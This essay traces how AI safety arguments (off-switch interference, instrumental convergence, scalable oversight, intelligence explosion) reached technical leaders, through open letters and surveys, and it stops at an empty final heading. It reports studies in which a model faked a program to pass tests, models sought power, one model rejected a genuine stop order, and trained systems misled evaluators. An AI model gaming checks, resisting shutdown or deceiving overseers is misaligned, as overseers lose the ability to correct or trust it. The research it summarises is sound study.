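# How AI safety concerns reach and persuade technical leaders in AI development

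## The people, the arguments and what it means to be persuaded

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with faults that users already meet, such as unreliable answers, and some with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large and lasting harm, including human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large panel of experts, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced versions of the worry about catastrophe in the early decades of computing. Experts still disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

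The views of technical leaders matter more than most in this dispute because these people decide what to build and how carefully to test it. A technical leader is someone whose technical standing or post lets them set the direction of AI research: a senior academic, a research head, a technical founder or chief executive, or a senior researcher at a laboratory. Most people who work in AI are not technical leaders. Researchers who study opinion in the field usually sample conference authors, meaning people with a paper at a leading machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Many of these people are doctoral students.

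The term "AI experts" also covers groups with different working conditions. Academics depend on peer review and grants. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Several described university departments where scepticism is taken as a sign of competence. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of runaway AI progress there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

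Industry engineers build products with machine learning, mostly at companies that do not train the most capable models. They seem the most inclined to see AI as a tool. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people on whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. On a five-point scale of agreement, industry respondents averaged 3.5, academics 3.1 and safety researchers 2.6. The industry group had only about 18 people, so the gap is only weak evidence of a difference.

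The leaders and senior researchers of frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are a third audience. Field and colleagues interviewed laboratory staff, who said that their coworkers discuss runaway progress at work and that their leaders encourage it. Staff may take the idea seriously because they have watched the technology improve up close or, as some of them suggested, because believers are more likely to take such jobs. Sceptical interviewees added that a company with investors to please has reasons to exaggerate what its systems will do. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and the seven current laboratory employees in the sample were research scientists; none held a leadership position.

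All these people tend to hear the case for catastrophic risk as a chain of claims. Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, gave a typical version in a talk for computer scientists. An AI system may end up with goals nobody intended. If it can plan ahead, it will have reason to stay running and gather resources. People may therefore get only one chance to build it correctly. The case often also includes the claims that human supervision weakens as systems improve and that AI may speed up its own development.

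### Goals that miss what the designers meant

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a training signal, in effect a score, and an automatic process adjusts the system until it scores well. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making the resulting system reliably pursue what its designers intend.

Sometimes the score is a poor measure of the aim, a fault that researchers call goal misspecification. Gates used the example of Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a boat that won races, but they rewarded points. The boat learned to circle one corner of the course collecting bonus items instead of racing. In other cases the score is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to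 collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that both faults happen but denies that they scale up to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. A catastrophe requires a system that would accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goal. The standard examples come from simple agents pursuing crude scores, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about what people mean and value. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research, it declined and gave the right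 moral reasons.

This is a good objection to the boat and the coin, but the chat with GPT-4o proves less than it seems to. A model can describe proper conduct in conversation and do something else when it has a task to finish. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. When GPT-5 mini could not compile a database program, it read the test file and built a fake program that returned the answers the tests expected. It laid out this plan openly in its written reasoning. The result weakens the idea that a model will follow an instruction once it understands it, though nothing here comes near a catastrophe and Thorstad's point about scale still holds.

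### Instrumental convergence and the off switch

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why a system with an unintended goal would be dangerous rather than merely annoying. It is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed it up in a line about a coffee-fetching robot, which Gates repeated to the Stanford audience: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

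A small calculation shows why an agent might stop people from switching it off. The agent gains 100 if it finishes its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it prevents the switch-off, which reduces its gain by 2, it gets 100 − 2 = 98. An agent that picks the option with the larger expected gain will interfere. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation, and the result is the same whether the 100 stands for cups of coffee or cured patients. In general, an agent that gains *V* from its task and faces a probability *p* of being switched off does better to interfere whenever interfering reduces its gain by less than *p* × *V*, which here is 10.

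The example assumes a good deal:

- The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value.
- It is able to block the switch-off, and the block never fails.
- Only the task counts for it, so defying its operators costs it nothing beyond the 2.
- It is certain that finishing the task is a good thing.
- The switch-off strikes like lightning, as likely when the agent is doing well as when it is doing harm.

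Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent cares only about its task. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave instrumental convergence its best-known statement, moved from the claim that certain means would be useful to many agents to the claim that many agents would pursue them. Thorstad argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. And an agent that does pursue power need not pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. In the numerical example, his objection holds up to a point. If the agent counts defiance of its operators as a loss of 10, interference is worth 88 and the agent leaves the switch alone. But if the task is worth 1,000, interference is again the better option,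 at 988 against 900. So the dispute depends on whether training gives a system scruples, and whether those scruples still restrain it when the potential gain is very large.

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. They proved that, across most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open, and hence by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander among forever. By the same theorem, most agents would now go there and stay. Either the danger is very easy to fix, or counting reshuffled rewards is a poor guide to the agents that people would actually train. In *Will artificial agents pursue power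 by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose goals are unknown, except when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people.

Another reply drops the assumption that the agent is certain of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed a robot that wants whatever a human wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human does so only when the plan would do harm, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

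Suppose the agent in the earlier example believes that its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 120 to the human and a 10% chance of doing damage worth −80. The plan is still worth 100 on average, and blocking the switch still leaves 98. But if the agent leaves the switch alone, and the human stops the plan only when it is harmful, the expected value is 0.9 × 120 = 108. The chance of a switch-off is still 10%, but it now prevents damage that would also be a loss under the agent's own objective.

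The reply depends on how reliably the human uses the switch. If the person presses it at random one time in ten, waiting is worth 90 again and the agent goes back to interfering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to have an off switch. They also show that a robot with more doubt than the facts warrant becomes less useful, and they warn that a robot with other ways to learn about its goal might disable the switch, learn, and decide for itself. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI can regain reasons to disable the switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a proof that, with an imperfectly rational human, the AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.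 These results all concern agents designed to doubt themselves in the right way, and they don't establish whether ordinary training produces such agents.

Azarm and colleagues tested for the behaviour that the simple calculation predicts. Across 2,800 tasks, after human reviewers had removed false alarms, their estimates of power-seeking ranged from zero to 5.6% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often seemed confused rather than scheming. A threat to terminate the model for poor results should have raised the rate, but before correction it was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. However, when the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code telling the model to stop work, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70% of the time because someone might be impersonating its operators. Readers will see this as sensible caution about forged orders if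 they are sceptical of the risk, or as a failed off switch if they are worried about it.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

Unintended goals would matter less if people could inspect an AI system's work and correct it. But training and testing both depend on someone's judgement of what the system produces. As the work gets harder to judge, those judgements contain more errors, and training begins to reward work that looks right even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them more accurate.

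Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer fully check themselves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews several. Supervisors can split a hard judgement into simpler ones and recombine the answers. They can have an AI give feedback based on written principles, or check each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. In another method, debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When that adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

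The best objection to the pessimists is that a supervisor need not be as capable as the system it supervises. Many people who could never write a novel can still correctly tell a novelist that the ending is weak. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model only criticised a stronger model's work, without solving problems or grading answers. The stronger model improved on tests of reasoning and alignment, even though the criticism sometimes gave only a general direction for revision. Benchmarks cannot establish whether this works when a system is trying to mislead its critic and nobody finds out afterwards who was right.

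Other researchers accept that a model may be untrustworthy and design protocols to contain it, an approach known as AI control. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), developers have begun to apply such techniques to working AI agents, though nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety argument based on them. The paper also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

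### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining argument is about pace. If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better AI systems, which will do the research better still. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the current version of this argument. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

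Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities. The first, λ, measures how much faster software improves when more researchers work on it, and the second, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers, and progress speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

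The obvious weak point is that research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. If those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that no explosion would occur. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, and the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes research's contribution look larger than it was. Data shortages, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that last months could slow progress further. Chan and colleagues raise these doubts themselves. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes are high enough to prepare for one, which is much easier to defend than a forecast that one will happen.

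Faster research is an indirect risk because it would leave less time to solve the problems of goals and supervision, with fewer people involved in the work. That may be why 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues counted it among the most severe and urgent risks, although the team had recruited some of them because they had written about it.

### Awareness, agreement, concern and action

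A researcher can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, or accept all of them and carry on as before. So it helps to distinguish four outcomes. Awareness means having met an argument, agreement means judging it valid, concern means thinking the risk matters, and action means changing one's work.

Suppose a student shows the off-switch calculation to Marta Keller, an invented professor of computer vision. She follows it easily but doesn't agree with the argument, which she thinks is silly because nobody would build an agent that cares only about its task. A year later, after watching a coding model fake its test results, she grants that the argument holds for any agent that pursues one goal hard enough. She still isn't concerned, because she expects no such agent for fifty years, and the hospital software her group works on is misreading scans today. Then she comes to expect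 such an agent sooner, and a 5% chance of disaster begins to seem intolerable to her. But she has three doctoral students on a medical-imaging grant, so she continues that work.

The order can vary in other ways. If a funder had offered Keller money for work on scalable oversight in that first year, she might have taken it because the problem was interesting, and someone counting safety papers would have assumed she was persuaded. Concern can also come before awareness. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while more than half knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

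### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents such as open letters, papers and company policies give dates and names. They show what a leader was willing to say in public, but seldom which argument, if any, persuaded them. First-person accounts give reasons, and they come from senior leaders whom surveys rarely reach, but these leaders are recalling their own change of mind and know that others will read their account.

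A survey can measure awareness and agreement separately in a large group, but the people who answer may not represent that group. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from 10% of them, and people who already had opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. Interviews bring out the reasoning behind an answer but have a similar problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and referrals. That sample is large enough to learn which reasons researchers give, but too small to learn how common each one is.

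Only experiments, which assign people at random, can show that a particular text or talk changed someone's mind. But they tend to measure stated opinion soon afterwards, and a person whose answer shifts on a five-point scale may not go on to start a new research programme. Records of outreach (deliberate contact intended to inform researchers about AI risk or draw them into safety research) can cover a longer period and include what people did, but without a comparison group they cannot show what the same people would have done anyway.

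The behaviour of AI systems is evidence about whether the arguments are true, but it affects persuasion only if researchers respond to it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured the property they claimed to, whether they covered all of that property, and whether their findings would carry over to real use. No study did well on real use. The team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. The systems in their review date from mid-2025 or earlier. A researcher who is not persuaded by one laboratory demonstration may therefore be weighing it properly rather than refusing to listen.

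Critical studies of the AI safety movement examine whether money and careers spread its concerns more than arguments do. They can trace who funded whom and who then hired whom. They are much less able to show whether someone who took funding already believed the arguments, and they cannot show whether the arguments are right.

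## The documentary record: how the concern entered mainstream AI research, up to 2025

### From a radio talk to a professional panel

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing argued that a machine could learn from experience much as a pupil does. He thought such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said this only in the last lines of the talk and proposed no remedy. His audience was the radio public, and two mathematicians and a philosopher who discussed the talk with him afterwards.

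I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces the passage. Specialists soon heard this in person. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, traces his best-known paper to talks at a 1962 conference on biocommunications and a January 1963 meeting of electrical engineers. In 1970 Good added that cutting the power might not work, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

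The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the question in 2008. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell and filled it with leading AI researchers. One of the panel's three groups dealt with the pace and control of AI. After months of email and telephone calls, the panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

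The technical leaders on the AAAI panel knew about the concern but were not persuaded by it. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group proposed outreach to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. It did see value in more research on checking how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study whether one was possible.

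Other researchers heard the argument and the reassurance together in July 2009, when Horvitz, Selman and six colleagues presented highlights of the panel's work in an hour-long session at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009). Horvitz (2014) later wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for a long-running series of reports on AI and society, that the series had its roots in the panel. His account is good evidence of the connection because he commissioned the panel and framed the reports. Most of the later links in this history lack such first-hand testimony.

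### A book and a reply in 2014

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a book-length case for catastrophic risk from AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote for general readers. Much of its early reach in technology came through famous people, above all Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter that August.

Computer scientists had mixed reactions. In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, Jaron Lanier (2014) complained that talk of machines taking over added "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. He asked readers to imagine a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print, and argued that the victims would be no better off if teenagers directed the drones instead of a program. Because the harm comes from the device that acts on the physical world, he concluded that society should control the device and that speculation about the algorithm is a distraction.

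That works well for drones but less well for a system that finds its own means. Stuart Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig of Google, raised roughly this problem in his reply on Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the passages that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced on its website, Russell pointed out that a capable decision-maker on the internet could already act through billions of screens and most of our infrastructure.

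He also put the central worry in terms that any engineer would recognise. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. This can happen without malice or consciousness. Take a factory controller that can adjust output, energy use and the temperature of the river outside, but is scored only on output (*n* = 3, *k* = 1). If a hotter river allows even slightly more output, the controller has a reason to keep heating it, and its objective sets no limit on the temperature.

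Russell said nobody in the field wanted to regulate basic research. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to fusion research, where scientists treat containment as part of their job. A researcher could accept that proposal without expecting a catastrophe soon, or at all.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter of 2015

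The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, brought these groups together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for the conference.

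About 80 people came. The main sessions covered economics, law, the route to human-level AI and, on the Sunday afternoon, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the Sunday session. The panel that followed included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years, mostly online, that advanced AI could kill everyone. The schedule left more than two hours free each weekend afternoon for talk on the beach. Some attendees may have had their first long conversation with someone from the other camp, though no record establishes how many.

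The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would publish a speaker's remarks without permission. This was sensible if they wanted candour, but it left little evidence of who changed their mind. The institute claimed in its *2015 a year in review* that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference. But the institute was describing the success of an event it had organised, and several of the most senior guests had plainly been thinking about safety for years.

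Selman's slides are more useful because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he said that researchers at the time had felt no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly, he said, because machine perception had finally begun to work. If he was right, much of the change came from technical progress rather than from Bostrom's book or any conference.

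The open letter that came out of the meeting, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. It has a few paragraphs on AI's progress and promise, a recommendation for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and one plain demand: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It does not contain the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence". An attached list of research topics ranged from economics and law to computer security.

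CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. The total now stands at 11,251. The prominent names fall into very different groups:

- heads of research and senior academics, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich
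- founders and chief executives, including DeepMind's three founders and Jen-Hsun Huang of Nvidia
- people who already worked on catastrophic risk, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky
- public figures from outside AI research, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak

AAAI's magazine printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2015. Russell, Dietterich and their eight coauthors all held senior posts in AI research or companies, so AAAI's members knew the names on the letter.

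Hardly anyone could disagree with a call for AI that does what people want, and critics at the time mostly objected to the alarm around it. That March, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

A signature shows that someone was willing to publicly support a text, or at least its general direction, and it reveals less about the signer's views the milder the text is. Yudkowsky signed because he thought the problem might kill everyone, and LeCun, who later became the field's best-known critic of that idea, signed too. A signature is poor evidence even that the signer knew the arguments about goals, off switches or self-improvement, since the letter contains none of them. The total of 11,251 signatures is not a survey either, because nobody counted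 the people who read the letter and declined to sign.

On 15 January, within days of the letter, Musk announced $10 million in grants for the kind of research it called for, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded. With these grants, researchers could be paid to work on the problem whether or not Bostrom had convinced them.

### "Concrete Problems" and the language of machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought the subject into ordinary technical work. Its six co-authors, who were at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote for people who train machine-learning systems and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

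| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away something valuable because nobody can check every decision. |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. |

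The paper persuades by turning each worry into a problem a reader could try to solve. Side effects are one example. A designer can't list in advance every vase a robot must not break, so the designer might penalize any change to the room, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between its present state *s*ᵢ and starting state *s*₀. But this gives the robot an incentive to resist changes that people make or that would have happened anyway. If someone moves a chair, the robot may put it back.

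A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This removes the chair problem but creates another, because if the robot is halfway across the room with a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing could be the most destructive option.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. This measure doesn't reliably track the size of an agent's impact. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it is either pressed or not. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives it much more empowerment, though the effect on the world is trivial. All of these proposals were partial solutions, of the kind that make a doctoral student want to spend a year working on the next one.

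"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out much of the original argument. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents, and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They mentioned the off switch only briefly, as an interesting problem in its own right, and called the risk of larger accidents difficult to gauge. Someone could agree with the whole paper and build a career on reward hacking without ever encountering instrumental convergence. This is consistent with the gap in awareness that Field found in a survey nine years later, although the survey cannot show that the paper contributed to it.

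Some critics thought the restatement was still too abstract. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to failures of deployed systems. In its analysis, the technical vocabulary covers part of what went wrong but leaves out the organisations and social settings in which people used the systems. This criticism is fair, since the original paper's main example is an imaginary robot, but it does little to weaken the case for studying the five problems.

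The book, the conference, the letter and the paper are connected, but the connections don't establish that each produced the next. The paper cites both Bostrom's book and the letter. Two of its co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work. But the paper credits its origins to informal essays that two of the co-authors had written. Its first paragraph begins with rapid progress in machine learning, which Selman thought had changed researchers' minds.

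Earlier documents may have led to later ones, faster progress may have prompted all of them, or a small group of people who already agreed may have written most of them. All three explanations could be partly true. Separating them would have required a comparable group of researchers in 2015 who saw the same technical progress but never encountered the letter or the people behind it, and the record contains no such group.

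### What the founders of the laboratories already believed

The founders of three of today's frontier laboratories knew about catastrophic risk before the open letter. The earliest evidence comes from DeepMind, which Legg founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". At the end of that year, he was forecasting human-level AI for around 2028, with 2025 as the single most likely year. According to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board when it bought DeepMind for about $500 million.

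Legg told TIME that he often brought up how soon AGI (here, AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can) might arrive, and the dangers it could pose, to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". He considered being comfortable with such ideas an important quality. If he chose colleagues partly for that quality, later enthusiasm for the subject at DeepMind would reflect selection as much as persuasion.

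OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Musk, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he proposed a new laboratory to Musk in an email later made public in their litigation. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from building advanced AI, and thought that someone other than Google should build it first.

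The public announcement was far gentler. It had one sentence about how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly, and much more about openness and broad benefit. Anyone who read only the announcement would underestimate how much fear shaped the founders' private reasoning. OpenAI was more explicit in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI first.

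Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on "Concrete Problems", and Jared Kaplan, whose comments are acknowledged in that paper. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company said it was founded because AI's effects might rival those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and nobody could be confident that the outcome would be good. It argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and therefore that a safety-minded company should build them. Anthropic was by then two years old and about to sell a product, so the statement is a company's explanation of itself as well as a record of motive.

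These founders knew the arguments, were concerned about them, and responded by building the technology. Someone who accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but expects it to arrive whatever they do may conclude that they had better build it themselves, and a rival can reason the same way. The laboratories are therefore an awkward example for anyone who expects persuasion to slow development. However, the evidence covers only a handful of people, who were already unusual before they founded anything.

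### Two public statements in 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and just after GPT-4's, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause.

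Bengio and Russell signed, as did Musk and Wozniak. Hinton did not, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, most of whom had no part in AI research.

In *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred who had public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The study was a course project with a small, lopsided sample, but it includes several technical leaders, and few others asked signatories for their reasons.

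Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line". One person admitted to not having read all of it. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and they often cited worries about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power.

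Other signatories held views much closer to the letter's text, though a list of names doesn't show how they differed from Vardi. James Koppel thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, worried that people might get only one chance to get the technology right.

In another of the interviews, Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said he believed the letter had given companies some cover for being cautious. He thought they probably had slowed down, but said nobody could know whether they would have rushed even faster without it.

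Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton called the letter misleading and said its "sci-fi" dangers distracted from real ones, such as careless reliance on unreliable tools and the growing power of a few companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a language-model paper cited in the letter said the letter ignored harms already happening to workers and the public. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

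The next statement left out nearly all of that. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Because it didn't call for a pause or blame any company, it attracted people who had not signed in March. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, but LeCun did not. Other signatories included Hinton, who had left Google that month and begun to warn about the technology in public, and Bengio, who had also changed his mind recently.

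The one-sentence statement is better evidence of belief than either of the longer letters in one respect: it made only one claim, so nobody could sign it for the sake of a paragraph about jobs. A research head who signed it was at least prepared to say that extinction was a risk worth serious effort. But the statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone worried about engineered viruses and someone worried about disobedient machines could both sign it. "Priority" is also vague, and the chief executives who signed went on training larger models.

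The main objection at the time concerned the companies' motives. Some critics suspected that they wanted to make their products sound powerful, or to encourage rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Others repeated the complaint that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. The suspicion about motives is hard to reconcile with Legg's 2011 interview, because DeepMind had no product to promote then. It is harder to dismiss for a company with customers and regulators. If conviction and commercial interest both favor signing, we cannot tell from a signature which one motivated it.

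### The international report and the call for a prohibition

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments backed an expert review of the science, with Bengio as its chair. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. Nearly a hundred experts contributed, and an advisory panel oversaw the work, with nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

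The report was for policymakers, so among technical leaders it probably had the most direct effect on those who had to write and review it. They had to go through the evidence on loss of control and agree on wording, which ended up describing their disagreement. Some experts thought the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but believed the possible damage was bad enough to deserve attention. Contributing to the report therefore shows that someone took the question seriously enough to debate how to describe it, but not which of those three views they held.

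The Future of Life Institute published another open letter in October 2025, although its website dates the text a month earlier. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far surpass people, lasting until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. By then, interest in the subject had spread well beyond computer scientists like those on AAAI's panel.

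Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, objected that the text was too vague to turn into law. The safety condition also poses a practical problem, because scientists may not be able to agree that a superintelligence is controllable without first building something close to one. Supporters could reply that this is a reason to wait. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the sentence about extinction two years earlier, did not sign the prohibition.

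## Surveys: which arguments researchers have not met

Signing an open letter does not show whether a researcher knows the arguments, and most AI researchers never signed one. Surveys are a more direct way to find out. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in February 2025, Field asked how well they knew each of the main safety ideas. The larger surveys, which go back to 2016, have mostly collected researchers' forecasts and worries, so they are better evidence of concern than of awareness.

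### Who answered and what they knew

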